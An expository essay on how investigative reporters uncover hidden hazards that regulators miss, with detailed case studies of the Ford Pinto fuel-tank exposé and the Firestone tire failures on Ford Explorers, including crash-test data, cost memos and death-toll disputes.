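# Investigative journalism as a detector of safety failures in hazardous industries

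## How reporters come to find dangers that regulators miss

*Story-Based Inquiry*, a manual for reporters published by UNESCO, defines investigative journalism as reporting that makes public what someone in power has concealed, or what has gone unnoticed because nobody has put the facts together (Hunter, 2026). Much of this work concerns corruption and crime, but some concerns physical dangers, such as a car, medicine, chemical plant or water supply that can injure people and is still being sold or operated. A hidden hazard is a danger of this kind that is already present in a product, plant or system but unknown to the public and often to the regulator. The Ford Pinto, the tap water of Flint, Michigan, and the Boeing 737 MAX are well-known American examples.

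Reporters are in most respects the worst equipped of the groups that can uncover hidden hazards. Government inspectors can enter a plant and demand its logs. Company engineers know the design and often see the first signs of trouble, though they answer to managers who need to ship the product. Courts can force a firm to hand over internal memos, but usually only after someone has been injured and sued. Insurers can track claims. A reporter has no right to enter a plant, no laboratory, and seldom an engineering degree. But a reporter can talk to all of these people, is not limited to one jurisdiction, and has no past approval of the product to defend.

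### Why a regulator can miss a hazard

A public agency with legal powers and trained staff can still fail to see a danger in its own field. Five reasons recur across industries:

- It has few inspectors for the number of sites in its charge, so a plant may go a long time without a visit.
- It relies on data from the firms themselves, and Sanders, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), in *What’s Missing From Railroad Safety Data*, found that loopholes had kept scores of alleged worker injuries and at least two deaths from the scrutiny of the Federal Railroad Administration.
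- It delegates part of the checking or approval to the company it oversees, which is why Doig, Kim and Mancera Cota (2025) opened their reporting on North American railroads by asking why these firms may inspect their own operations.
- It grows close to the industry and may fit the standard to the plant, as Don (2011) reported for the Associated Press of American nuclear power, where cracked steam generator tubes leaked radioactivity and an easier test then let the plants pass.
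- It is reluctant to admit an earlier error, and a warning about a product it has already approved is also a complaint about the approval.

A regulator's closeness to the industry is the hardest of these explanations to prove. After the Fukushima accident, Sullivan (2011), writing for the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, revisited a near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, where only a pencil-thin layer of stainless steel had held back radioactive coolant. Critics cited the case as evidence that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was too lenient. The near miss shows that inspection came very late, but not whether the cause was friendliness with the industry, thin staffing or misjudgement.

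In other cases, somebody in the system already knew about the danger. The Goldsmith Awards' *FAA* citation honours the journalist Elizabeth Marchak for articles on the Federal Aviation Administration, which did not act on its own inspectors' reports of unsafe planes, improper maintenance and inadequate training at low-cost airlines. Companies also fail to act on warnings. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), information that could have prevented the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 already existed in similar incidents at other plants, repeated trouble with the same equipment and critiques of operator training, but neither the plant nor the industry changed its practice. Reporters can uncover such cases without making a scientific discovery if they have access to the right people and documents.

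### The steps of an investigation

An investigation begins with a tip or a pattern. Hunter's manual describes how reporters find stories in details that ordinary news leaves unexplained, in what people around them say and in what they see for themselves. He advises following one sector for a long time, since an odd event stands out only to someone who knows what is normal there. Newsrooms then filter the ideas. *NPR has a small investigative reporting unit* (Castillo, 2025) describes the short test used by Robert Little, chief investigations editor at NPR, the American public radio network: the idea must be original, reporters must have a realistic way to answer the question, and the answer must matter. This is reasonable for a small team, but a safety inspector would choose differently. A grave hazard with no data and no willing witnesses fails on feasibility, and a slow, dull one may never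 look important enough.

The reporter next writes down a hypothesis, a statement precise enough for evidence to refute. Hunter came to this method in the mid-1990s, when an editor told him that doctors were killing premature babies to keep them from growing up disabled, and asked him to prove it. He found no such killings. Library statistics showed that premature births had declined from 1970 until 1984, the year a law made it a crime for physicians to deny care to disabled premature infants, and had then risen quickly. He could prove something close to the reverse of what the editor had told him, that doctors were keeping severely disabled children alive while legislators cut the budgets of the institutions that looked after them.

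Reporters also use documents, many of them from the regulator's own files. They can obtain these through a records request, which is a legal demand for papers that a public body holds. In the United States, such requests usually rest on the Freedom of Information Act or a state equivalent. Jennifer Gollan of the radio programme *Reveal* used that act and human sources to investigate American shipbuilders, including a Mississippi yard that its workers had nicknamed the Death Yard. According to the Online Journalism Awards, she established a trend of serious accidents and workplace hazards followed by very small fines from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator. The agency had issued those fines itself, and Gollan showed the pattern by comparing them.

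Insiders help reporters learn which documents to request and what those documents leave out. Some are whistleblowers, people who disclose wrongdoing or danger in their own organisation to a superior, an authority or the press; others only answer questions. In *Nuclear Negligence*, Malone and Cary (2017) combined contractor and government reports with what officials in bomb-related work told them, and found unpublicised accidents at American nuclear weapons sites, some of which had caused avoidable radiation exposure. Documents alone can mislead reporters. A companion article to the railroad investigation by Sanders and colleagues describes how, after a brakeman named Chris Cole lost both legs at work, railroad officials removed evidence before state regulators could see it and left key facts out of their reports.

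When neither files nor insiders settle the question, reporters can commission tests or analyse data themselves. *Seeking Comment for Your Investigation*, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), describes how South Africa's *Sunday Times* hired a building inspector to examine public housing that had collapsed in a mild storm. He found a dozen major problems with the construction materials. Reporters can also investigate remotely by analysing data. Castillo describes how two NPR journalists transcribed and analysed more than 2,000 hours of emergency radio traffic from the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. They showed how firefighters had lost water early on and, in a second report, how power lines had sparked new blazes while crews were still fighting the original fires.

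Outside experts and a fact-checker then check the story, with the fact-checker going through it line by line and asking for the source of every assertion. Hunter cites Ariel Hart, a fact-checker at the *Columbia Journalism Review*, who had never checked a story without finding a mistake. Errors in the frame, the overall account into which the facts fit, matter more here than misspelled names. Reporters who have spent months on a hypothesis tend to favour evidence that confirms it, so Hunter recommends pursuing rival explanations just as hard and paying most attention to sources who say the account is not quite right. This is probably the most important step when the story concerns a technical hazard, because a reporter can quote every document correctly and still misjudge the danger.

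The reporter then presents the findings to the company or agency before publication and asks for comment, a step known as right of reply. Reporters usually send a letter that lists the main assertions, requests an interview and sets a deadline. Will Fitzgibbon of the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists told GIJN that the notice can run from a day to a month, and that his team allowed four weeks in its most complex investigations. ProPublica described one effort that included a telephone call on August 29, a message to an agency's chief of staff on September 8 and, a week later, a letter sent by courier to an official's home. The practice is fair to the accused and also helps catch technical errors, since the firm's engineers are best placed to find them. However, if the hazard is real, people remain exposed to it during the notice period.

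A lawyer reads the text last. According to Hunter, courts in most countries ask whether the reporter had sufficient proof, whether they ignored contrary information, and whether they acted in the public interest or from a private grudge. Legal review therefore removes claims that the evidence cannot support. It presumably also removes some true claims, because a hazard can be real before anyone can prove it in court.

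After a report is published, a company, regulator, court or legislature may respond with a step such as a recall, an inspection or a new rule, but often none of them does anything.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and lead time

Reporters can be judged in the same terms as any detector, such as a smoke alarm or a medical test. A hit is a real hazard that they report, and a miss is one that they don't. A false alarm is a report of a hazard that was absent or much smaller than they claimed. An editor who demands less proof will get more hits but also more false alarms. A false alarm can ruin a sound product and the people who make it, while a miss leaves users exposed to something that may kill them.

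A list of famous exposures is a poor guide to how often journalism catches hazards, because successful investigations win prizes and are easy to find afterwards, while missed hazards leave little trace. Jonas Heese, a Harvard Business School professor who studies corporate misconduct, told Nieman Reports that his figures were conservative because official records contain only the violations that somebody detected. Some places and agencies also have fewer reporters covering them. Seifter (2018), a legal scholar, found that American state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and a shrinking state-level press follow them less closely.

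A report counts as a hit if the product or plant was unsafe when the report appeared, even if no accident follows. If the company reads the report and repairs the fault, nobody is hurt, and its lawyers can later say that there was never much danger.

An early warning is information made public soon enough that acting on it could prevent further harm. Lead time is the time between the warning and that harm. If a report appears in March and the explosion comes in November, the lead time is eight months. Whether that is enough depends on how long the response takes. A city can tell people within a day to stop drinking the water, but a manufacturer that has to design a new part, produce it and fit it to a million cars may need more than a year.

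### Before, between and after

Reporting is most valuable before a hazard has caused serious harm. It is also most difficult then, because reporters must persuade readers of the danger without victims to interview or wreckage to photograph. Their evidence is likely to be engineers' memos, failed inspections and near misses.

Reporting can also come after the first harm but before later harm. The evidence is much better by then, because there are injured people, lawsuits and accident files, but the danger remains. In the shipyard investigation, for example, workers had already had serious accidents, and others were still working under the same conditions. The lead time is zero for someone already injured, but it may be months or years for the next person. This second opportunity exists for most products that injure people one at a time, though it may not exist for a plant that can kill thousands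 in one night.

Some reports come only after the harm is done. *Watching the Watchers*, by Leffler and Strott, describes how reporters uncovered years of regulatory failure in Texas after a massive fire at a petrochemical storage facility. In 1991, the French journalist Anne-Marie Casteret exposed the sale of blood products contaminated with the AIDS virus in the mid-1980s. Her work helped to obtain justice for the victims, despite resistance from high officials. Reports like these come too late to warn the people already harmed, but they may warn others who face the same danger. For example, an account of a fire at one tank farm may reach people who live beside another in time.

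### Finding, verifying, spreading and forcing action

When people say the press exposed a hazard, they may mean that it found the hazard, verified it, made it widely known, or made the company or regulator act. One report seldom does all four. Government inspectors had found the problems at the low-cost airlines, and Marchak's articles made them known. Anyone could see that the houses were falling down, but the *Sunday Times*'s inspector established what was wrong with the materials. A hazard can also be widely known without anyone acting on it. A newspaper investigation of ammonium nitrate, an explosive fertiliser, found that regulations approved years earlier remained unfinished and unenforced, according to a summary by the American association Investigative Reporters and Editors (IRE).

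One way publicity leads to action is through legislators. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, a paper on political oversight, describes how politicians monitor agencies through "fire-alarm" signals from the media, interest groups and unhappy constituents, which require far fewer resources than constant supervision. The paper argues that regulatory decisions become biased and inconsistent when these signals are too coarse for the complexity of the field. A headline that a product kills is a coarse signal. It can force an agency to act without showing how large the risk is or which remedy would work, and a false alarm can prompt the same reaction as a real danger.

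Publicity alone also forces less change than is popularly believed. *The Journalism of Outrage* (1991), by David Protess and colleagues, contrasts the popular view, that public anger compels leaders to respond, with a coalition model, in which reporters get results alongside officials and civic groups who already want a change. Hunter reads their studies as strong support for the coalition model, but warns that a reporter who works with one side of a dispute risks a conflict of interest. He also cites a count by the scholar James T. Hamilton of 314 investigations by one North Carolina reporter, Pat Stith, between 1966 and 2008. Even this unusually productive career led to about one law for every ten investigations, 31 in all, though it had other results, including fines and repayments. Persistence seems to help. When Casteret's first article on the contaminated blood appeared, she had nine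 more ready, each answering a falsehood she expected from her opponents, and she used them all.

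## The Ford Pinto fuel tank, 1977

The Pinto was a small, cheap car that Ford sold in North America from 1970 to 1980. In models built before 1977, a rear-end collision at moderate speed could rupture the fuel tank and start a fire. The journalist Mark Dowie described the danger in the magazine *Mother Jones* in autumn 1977, and Ford agreed to recall the cars the following June. Teachers of business ethics have used the case ever since as an example of a company that weighed its customers' lives against its profits. The defect was real, but two of the best-known claims about the case, on the number of deaths and the purpose of Ford's cost-benefit memo, are much less well supported than their fame suggests.

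### A tank behind the rear axle

The California Court of Appeal's decision in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) describes the design in detail. Because a jury had found against Ford, the judges had to resolve conflicts in the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour. Their account is therefore the plaintiffs' version of the facts, as the jury accepted it.

Ford began work on the Pinto in 1968 under Lee Iacocca, then a vice president, who wanted it to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The company was in a hurry and let styling determine more of the engineering than usual. Carmakers in Europe and Japan preferred to put the tank of such a small car above the rear axle, because there is little crush space (bodywork that can fold up in a collision) between the axle and the bumper. The Pinto's tank sat behind the axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of crush space. Its bumper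 was little more than a strip of chrome, and the rear of the body lacked the reinforcing beams of Ford's overseas models. The differential housing, a casing around the gears in the middle of the axle, sat just ahead of the tank and had a projecting flange and a row of exposed bolt heads.

When another car hit a Pinto from behind, the rear end folded and pushed the tank forward onto these bolts, which could puncture it. The filler pipe could also tear out of the tank. If the seams between the wheel wells and the floor opened as well, fuel sprayed into the passenger compartment, where a spark could ignite it.

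According to the plaintiffs' expert, Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway on May 28, 1972, because of a faulty carburettor float, and a Ford Galaxie hit it at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. Gray died of her burns a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns to his face and entire body.

Ford had already seen this kind of failure in its own crash tests. Federal regulators had proposed that cars made in 1972 should withstand a collision with a fixed barrier at 20 miles per hour without losing much fuel, and that later cars should do so at 30. Pinto prototypes leaked too much fuel when a moving barrier struck them at 21 miles per hour. Within months of putting the Pinto on sale, Ford also drove a production car backwards into a fixed barrier at that speed. In a confidential report quoted in the textbook chapter *1978: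 Ford Pinto Recall*, the engineer H. P. Snider recorded that the rear end crushed by 18 inches, nearly twice the space available, in 91 milliseconds. The filler pipe came out and the tank leaked from a puncture.

Modified cars did much better. A rubber bladder inside the tank held the fuel in at 21 miles per hour, a Pinto with two added beams did not leak at 20, and vehicles with the tank above the axle passed at 31. None of these changes was expensive, according to the costs the court listed:

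| Change | Cost per car |
|---|---|
| Rear axle with a smooth differential housing | $2.10 |
| Shield between the housing and the tank | $2.35 |
| Stronger bumper | $2.60 |
| Side beams and cross beams | $4.20 |
| Shock-absorbing "flak suit" for the tank | $4.00 |
| Tank within a tank, placed over the axle | $5.08 to $5.79 |
| Nylon bladder inside the tank | $5.25 to $8.00 |
| Eight more inches of crush space | $6.40 |
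| Tank over the axle with a protective barrier | $9.95 |

The beams, smooth axle, better bumper and extra crush space would have cost $15.30 in total. The court found that these changes would have made the tank safe if a car the size of the Galaxie hit the Pinto at 34 to 38 miles per hour, about the speed of the crash that killed Gray. A tank over the axle would have been safe at 50 miles per hour or more.

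### What Dowie reported

Dowie's article, *Pinto Madness*, appeared in the September/October 1977 issue of *Mother Jones* after a six-month investigation. He made four main charges:

- Ford rushed the Pinto into production in just under 25 months, when a new model normally took about 43.
- Its engineers learned from crash tests that the tank ruptured easily, but the factory machinery was already being made, so top officials went ahead.
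- Ford then lobbied for eight years against a federal standard that would have forced it to change the tank.
- It waited that long because an internal analysis put a dollar value on human life and found that safety did not pay.

Dowie had extensive documents to support the first three. By his account, the magazine had studied hundreds of reports and documents on rear-end collisions and held internal records of more than 40 Ford crash tests. In those tests, the tank had ruptured in every unmodified Pinto hit at over 25 miles per hour. Ford had run eleven of the tests before production, and only three cars had passed, each with an added part. One had a plastic baffle between the tank and the bolts, which cost a dollar and weighed a pound. The second had a piece of steel behind the tank, and the third had a rubber bladder, which a confidential Ford cost analysis priced at $5.08 installed. Campaigners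 had already collected some of this material. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, says in *Ford Pinto Fuel-Fed Fires* that Dowie used documents from its files.

Dowie also spoke to engineers inside Ford who would not let him use their names. One recalled a colleague, Lou Tubben, who by 1971 was so worried about fuel tanks that he asked his boss if he could present safer designs. The boss agreed and invited all the company's engineers and key production planners, but only the boss and Tubben came. Another engineer told Dowie that safety was not the issue, because a tank above the axle would leave room in the trunk for only one set of golf clubs. Leslie Ball, a retired safety chief of NASA's manned space programme, called the Pinto's release the most reprehensible decision in the history of American engineering.

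Dowie's account of the regulator is probably the part of the article that has aged best. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety, had proposed its fuel-leak rule, Standard 301, in 1968. Ford first objected that car fires were rare. NHTSA commissioned studies, one of which found that 400,000 cars burned every year, killing more than 3,000 people. Ford then argued that rear-end collisions were rare, and the agency did more research and found that they were seven and a half times as likely as frontal ones to spill fuel. Ford next argued that the victims would have died from the impact anyway. In further studies, investigators found a growing number of victims in burned cars who had no cuts or broken bones. The rear-impact test finally applied to cars of the 1977 model year. NHTSA thus knew about the general danger for years, but it had to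 answer each objection before it could make a rule, so Ford could delay the rule by raising new ones.

Until then, no federal rule covered rear impacts, so a reporter or inspector who checked only whether the Pinto met federal standards would have found nothing wrong.

The 1977 Pinto passed the test when it finally came, which surprised the agency's engineer. The only obvious change to the car was the plastic baffle. The new standard did not apply to the more than two million older Pintos still on the road.

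Dowie gave less support for his estimate of the deaths than for his other claims. He wrote that, by conservative estimates, 500 people who would otherwise have escaped serious injury had burned to death in Pintos, and that the number could be as high as 900, but he did not say who had made these estimates or how. He also predicted that seventy or more people would burn to death in the older Pintos every year for many years.

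### The cost-benefit memo

The most famous document in the case is a seven-page Ford memo on fatalities from fuel leaks and fires. *Mother Jones* printed its central table separately, as *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). Ford's analysts compared the cost of fitting an $11 improvement to every new vehicle with the value of the deaths, injuries and burned vehicles it would prevent:

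| | Number | Dollars each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| Cars | 11 million | $11 | $121.0 million |
| Light trucks | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
| **Cost** | | | **$137.5 million** |

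Ford gave the cost of the improvement as $137 million, about 2.8 times its benefit on these figures. The improvement would have broken even at about $4 a vehicle, or if a life had been valued at about $690,000.

The table's heading refers to the static rollover test, in which testers turn a vehicle over and measure how much fuel leaks out. The table does not cover rear-end collisions, although it is usually said to show that Ford found it cheaper to pay the families of burned Pinto owners than to fix the tank. The Center for Auto Safety describes the memo in much the same way. The 12.5 million vehicles represent the annual sales of the whole American market, while Ford was making about half a million Pintos a year. The $200,000 came from NHTSA, not from an estimate of what a lawsuit would cost. In 1972 the agency had valued a life at $200,725 for its own calculations, after pressure from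 the car industry, by Dowie's account.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, made these corrections in a 1991 article, "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case". *Posts Tagged 'Ford'*, a page on Overlawyered, a legal blog sceptical of product-liability suits, summarises him as showing that the memo covered all American cars, dealt with rollovers and did not estimate Ford's liability.

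Some of this was in Dowie's article. He reported that Ford's director of automotive safety had attached the memo to a letter to the Department of Transportation, so it was an argument to the government about a proposed rule. But the table supports neither his claim that the $11 change would also have protected tanks in rear-end collisions nor his treatment of the memo as the reason Ford had gone so long without changing the Pinto.

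Dowie's criticism of the numbers was better. Ford had assumed one serious burn injury for each death, whereas Andrew McGuire of the Northern California Burn Center put the ratio at ten to one. With 1,800 injuries at $67,000 each, the benefit rises to about $158 million, more than the improvement would have cost. This figure is a little high, because McGuire's ratio may include burns too minor to be valued at $67,000. Dowie also objected that fires could be prevented for much less than $11 per vehicle. However, putting a $5.08 bladder in all 12.5 million vehicles would have cost $63.5 million, still more than Ford's figure for the benefit. The result therefore depended mainly on how many people Ford assumed would survive with serious burns.

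A less famous document fits the popular story much better. In April 1971, when the Pinto had been on sale for some months, Ford managers discussed a report on what a proposed federal fuel-system standard would cost and how much they could save by deferring even minimal fixes. The California Court of Appeal treated the report as support for the testimony of Harley Copp, a former Ford executive in charge of crash testing. Copp told the jury that the highest level of management had put the car into production knowing the tank was vulnerable, and had left out the fixes to save money. The report and testimony support the claim that Ford put cost before safety in the Pinto's design far more strongly than the memo does, though Copp was the plaintiffs' main witness and Ford disputed his account.

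### From a forgotten petition to a recall

The Center for Auto Safety had asked NHTSA to recall the Pinto in April 1974, after lawyers told it of three deaths and four serious injuries. The petition sat at the agency for three years. After Dowie's article appeared, the Center resubmitted the petition, and this time NHTSA opened an investigation and ran its own crash tests. In one test, at just over 30 miles per hour, a 1976 Pinto lost all its fuel in less than a minute.

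Meanwhile, a jury in Orange County, California, was hearing Grimshaw's lawsuit. In February 1978 it awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. According to the Center, the jurors chose the punitive sum because it was slightly more than the $124 million Ford had earned on the Pinto. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the court of appeal upheld the result in 1981.

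On May 8, 1978, NHTSA told Ford that it had made an initial finding of a safety defect in 1971 to 1976 model-year Pintos and the similar Mercury Bobcat, except for station wagons. It scheduled a public hearing for June 14. On June 9, Ford agreed to a recall, which covered 1.5 million Pintos and 30,000 Bobcats according to the Center. In its formal report of June 15, Ford estimated that 1.4 million of the cars were still in use and repeated that it disagreed with the agency about the danger. The report is in NHTSA's file on a later car, *DP09005 & PE10031 Jeep Grand Cherokee* (2011), because the Center submitted it as a precedent for recalling a vehicle that met the fuel-system standard.

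The repair took less than an hour. Dealers fitted a longer filler pipe with a better seal and put a plastic shield between the tank and the axle, much like the baffle Ford had tested before production. Ford told owners that the repair would not make the older cars equal to the 1977 model, but would significantly reduce the risk. It acknowledged in a bulletin to dealers that bad publicity had made customers anxious.

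Ford agreed to the recall nine months after the article, and owners could get the repair about a year after it. The first petition had come more than three years before the article. People died in that time, and the Center counts six deaths in Pinto fires between June 9, 1978, when Ford agreed to the recall, and mid-September, when dealers had the parts.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to Dowie. The Center credits its own petition, the article and the Grimshaw verdict together. The Grimshaw trial lasted six months, so it must have begun at about the time the article appeared, and Gray's family and Grimshaw had sued well before that. A jury would have heard about the crash tests even if *Mother Jones* had never published the article. But NHTSA had had the petition since 1974 and investigated only after the danger became a national story. It seems likely that publicity prompted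 the investigation, while campaigners supplied the documents and the formal request that the agency had to answer.

Three of the six who died that summer were young women whose Pinto was hit by a van in Indiana. A grand jury in Elkhart indicted Ford on criminal charges over their deaths. Richard Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described a steady flow of hostile publicity before the trial. Ford argued that it could not get a fair hearing in Elkhart and had the case moved about fifty miles to Winamac, a small town.

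On March 13, 1980, the jury acquitted Ford. It had to decide whether Ford had failed to warn owners or offer repairs before the day of the crash, a narrower question than whether the tank was dangerous. The Center for Auto Safety, which was not a neutral source, attributed the verdict to the van's speeding and to the judge's exclusion of NHTSA's crash tests while jurors saw tests that favoured Ford. Even without that explanation, the acquittal is weak evidence about the tank either way.

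### The dispute over the death toll

Schwartz also revisited the number of deaths. NHTSA had identified 38 rear-end collisions between 1971 and 1977 in which a Pinto leaked fuel or caught fire, and 27 people died in these collisions. The figures appear in a paper quoted in a reader's comment on The Autopian, a car website. The trade publication WardsAuto also attributes the figure of 27 to Schwartz, whose article a Ford manager had cited to its columnist to correct the record. People on the other side of the dispute use the number too, as in *Road Kill* (Anderson 2000), a profile of Grimshaw's lawyer.

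Dowie's range is between 18 and 33 times NHTSA's count of 27 deaths in seven years. NHTSA could count only the crashes it knew about, so the true toll may well have been higher. The six deaths in roughly three months in the summer of 1978 are some evidence of this, since NHTSA's count averages only about four a year. But three of the six died in a single crash, and by then the police and lawyers knew to look for Pinto fires. For even Dowie's lower figure of 500 to be right, NHTSA would have had to miss about 19 deaths in every 20. Nobody has shown that it did, and without a method behind the 500 there is no reason to prefer it.

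Schwartz also compared the Pinto with rival small cars and found its overall record ordinary. According to the comment on The Autopian, it had fewer total deaths per million vehicles than average. These figures are good evidence against calling the Pinto a death-trap, since someone choosing a small car in the 1970s would not have been much safer in another one. But most people who die in cars do not die in rear-end fires, so the total may not show a serious weakness in the tank. Those who defend the original charge reply that the defect was real regardless of the number of deaths. Their argument is stronger, because in Ford's tests and later in NHTSA's, the tank ruptured in the way Dowie described, and parts costing a few dollars made it safer.

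Another revision concerns who was to blame. Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, used original documents and interviews to argue that nobody at Ford decided to market an unsafe car. In their view, the Pinto was the routine product of separate departments, and the usual story ignores the industry and regulations around them. Copp testified to the opposite, and the California Court of Appeal concluded that the crash results had reached the executives who approved production. Even so, the court's account of the approvals is partly compatible with Lee and Ermann's. Engineers signed off their components to their supervisors, who signed off to theirs, until the whole car reached Iacocca, and a bad tank can pass up such a chain without anyone asking whether it should be sold.

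Dowie's evidence on this point was mixed. He accused top officials of making a deliberate choice, but when he asked whether anyone had told Iacocca about the tank, an unnamed engineer answered "Hell no" and said that anyone who did would have been fired. If that is true, Ford staff's fear of reporting problems was at least partly to blame.

The warning about the tank was correct, unlike the false alarms that other carmakers have faced (see "Two television reports on cars"), and it came in time for many owners who were still driving unrepaired cars. But Dowie overstated the death toll, probably by a wide margin, and read far too much into the memo. He made all his claims with the same confidence, so readers could not easily have told the strong ones from the weak ones. NHTSA did not have to rely on his account, because it could buy Pintos and crash-test them.

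## Two television reports on cars: Firestone tires, 2000, and the Audi 5000, 1986

Tires fail for many reasons, such as nails, wear and low pressure, so a defective tire is harder to recognise than a fuel tank that bursts in crash tests. In February 2000, the Houston television station KHOU linked one family of Firestone tires to deaths in Ford Explorers, and later investigation confirmed the link. In November 1986, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* told viewers that the Audi 5000 could surge forward while the driver's foot was on the brake, a claim that was probably wrong. Both teams relied on distressed owners and on experts who worked for people suing the manufacturer.

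### Thirty deaths and 14 million tires

Ford had fitted Firestone tires to the Explorer, its popular sport utility vehicle, since production began in 1990. The tires were steel-belted radials, which have two layers of steel cord, called belts, under the tread. NHTSA's *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001) describes how they failed. Cracks started at the edge of the upper belt, where the strain is greatest and rubber bonds poorly to the cut ends of the cords. They then spread between the belts until the tread and upper belt could tear away at high speed. A strip of rubber called the belt wedge is meant to slow such cracks, but until the spring of 1998 Firestone generally made it thinner than its competitors did. The tires usually failed after several years of use, mostly in southern states. A driver who lost a rear tread at speed could lose control, and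 the vehicle might then roll over.

*Local Heroes* (Shepard, 2000) traces KHOU's story to a routine call in late November 1999, when Anna Werner, a reporter in the station's new investigative unit, asked a local lawyer for news. He mentioned a mother who had died when a tire lost its tread and her vehicle rolled over. That case led nowhere, but he sent Werner to a second lawyer, and she learned of Cynthia Jackson, who had lost her husband and both legs in a similar crash. Jackson's settlement with Ford and Firestone was secret, but her lawyer could discuss the facts, and he led Werner to related cases. By January she had found more than two dozen, involving nearly 30 deaths.

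Werner and her producer, David Raziq, did not know whether this was a lot for the 14.4 million tires Firestone had made of these models. They asked Joan Claybrook, who had run NHTSA in the late 1970s and had ordered the recall of an earlier Firestone tire. She said the real number of cases was probably 20 times as high and that the government was almost certainly not tracking them. This was an informed guess, and Claybrook was by then a campaigner, leading the consumer group Public Citizen. Multiplying the deaths by 20 would have given about 600, roughly three times the number NHTSA later recorded. The inflated death toll for the Pinto was a larger exaggeration.

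The nine-minute report aired on February 7, 2000. It included Jackson, other victims, Claybrook and a former Firestone worker who described pressure to meet quotas and the use of old rubber. Raziq later said the team could not say conclusively that there was a problem and had wanted to ask whether there was one. Three days after the broadcast, Firestone accused the station of "falsehoods and misrepresentations".

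Another Houston station, KPRC, had come close to the same story more than three years earlier. It reported on three crashes involving Firestone tires and Explorers, including one that killed a local television reporter, and quoted Firestone as saying it would investigate. The KPRC reporter who covered the crashes left in 1997, and the station never returned to the subject.

### Why the regulator had not acted

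In July 1998, Samuel Boyden, a researcher at State Farm, the largest American car insurer, e-mailed NHTSA about 21 failures of these tires, 14 of them on Explorers. Representative Billy Tauzin said at a hearing in September 2000 that Boyden had later telephoned with 10 more cases from 1998 and 35 from 1999. Sue Bailey, the head of NHTSA, testified (House Committee on Commerce, 2001) that an employee had reviewed the e-mail and decided it did not merit further work, and that the agency had no record of the calls. She pointed out that the 21 claims covered eight years and that Firestone had made about 47 million tires of the types in question.

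NHTSA's files seemed to confirm this judgement. By the end of 1999 they held 46 complaints, about one for every million tires. Ken Weinstein, its head of safety assurance, said the complaints were "nothing against the background noise", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety Agency Takes Heat Over Firestone Tire Recall* (2000). He had learned of State Farm's e-mail only that week, two years after Boyden sent it. Claybrook answered that the agency's engineers were hiding behind statistics. In 1993, for example, the agency received only four tire complaints, but these involved at least three deaths.

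Claybrook had the better argument, because the 46 complaints showed how many people had thought to tell NHTSA, not how many tires had failed. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Office of Defects Investigation* (2002) found that, in a random sample of 59 investigations NHTSA opened in 1998, the agency held 483 complaints and the manufacturers held 5,235. The gap was wider for Firestone, which had recorded 193 injury claims and 2,288 property damage claims and was a defendant in 66 lawsuits by the time NHTSA opened its investigation.

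According to Tauzin, the company's data also showed that Firestone's plant in Decatur, Illinois, made 17 to 18 percent of the tires in question but accounted for 57 percent of the tread separations in 1999. Random punctures and careless owners would not produce such a pattern. Similarly, two-thirds of the cases on State Farm's short list involved one model of vehicle.

However, NHTSA normally asked a manufacturer for its claims only after opening an investigation, and it would not open one without a trend in the complaints. Mark Skertic of the *Chicago Sun-Times* ran into this problem in January 2000. He had found about 100 accidents involving several brands of tire, in which 43 people had died. He told Shepard that when he called NHTSA, the agency replied that people would report a problem if there were one.

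Others knew of failures but did not share the information, in some cases because they were not allowed to. Courts had forbidden lawyers to share Firestone's documents, to protect trade secrets. Ford had replaced the tires on Explorers around the Arabian Gulf in September 1999 and in Malaysia and Thailand in February 2000, but NHTSA's rules did not require it to report actions abroad. Tauzin read out a memo showing that Firestone's lawyers had objected to the Saudi plan, partly because they believed Ford and Firestone would have to notify the Department of Transportation.

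### From scattered accidents to a recall

Most of the people involved saw each crash as an accident. An owner could blame debris on the road, an accident record might omit the brand of tire, and a lawyer might know only of his own client. KHOU described the failure precisely enough for owners to recognise it. The station's phones rang all evening, and many callers told Werner that the same thing had happened to them. NHTSA then asked KHOU to broadcast its hotline number. Rae Tyson, the agency's spokesman, told Shepard that virtually all the new complaints came from Texas. This is good evidence that the broadcast caused the increase in complaints, rather than a sudden change in the tires.

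Bailey gave the committee the running totals:

| Date | Complaints known to NHTSA | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1999 | 46 | not given |
| May 2, 2000 | 90 | 4 |
| August 1, 2000 | 193 | 21 |
| August 9, 2000 | over 300 | 46 |
| August 31, 2000 | 1,400 | 88 |

Most of these people had died before the summer. The total rose largely because owners, lawyers and reporters were telling the agency about earlier crashes. On May 2, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and within days it sent Ford and Firestone detailed requests for their records.

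National news organisations were slower. CBS did not follow up its own affiliate's story, but local stations in Miami and Los Angeles ran reports and the *Sun-Times* published Skertic's series. On July 31, KHOU reported that Ford was replacing the tires in Venezuela. Some NHTSA officials had known about Ford's foreign campaigns since mid-May, when a Ford executive mentioned them in conversation, but had not told the public. *USA Today* took up the story on August 2, and two days later NHTSA suggested a recall. On August 9, Firestone recalled 14.4 million tires, of which about 6.5 million were still in use.

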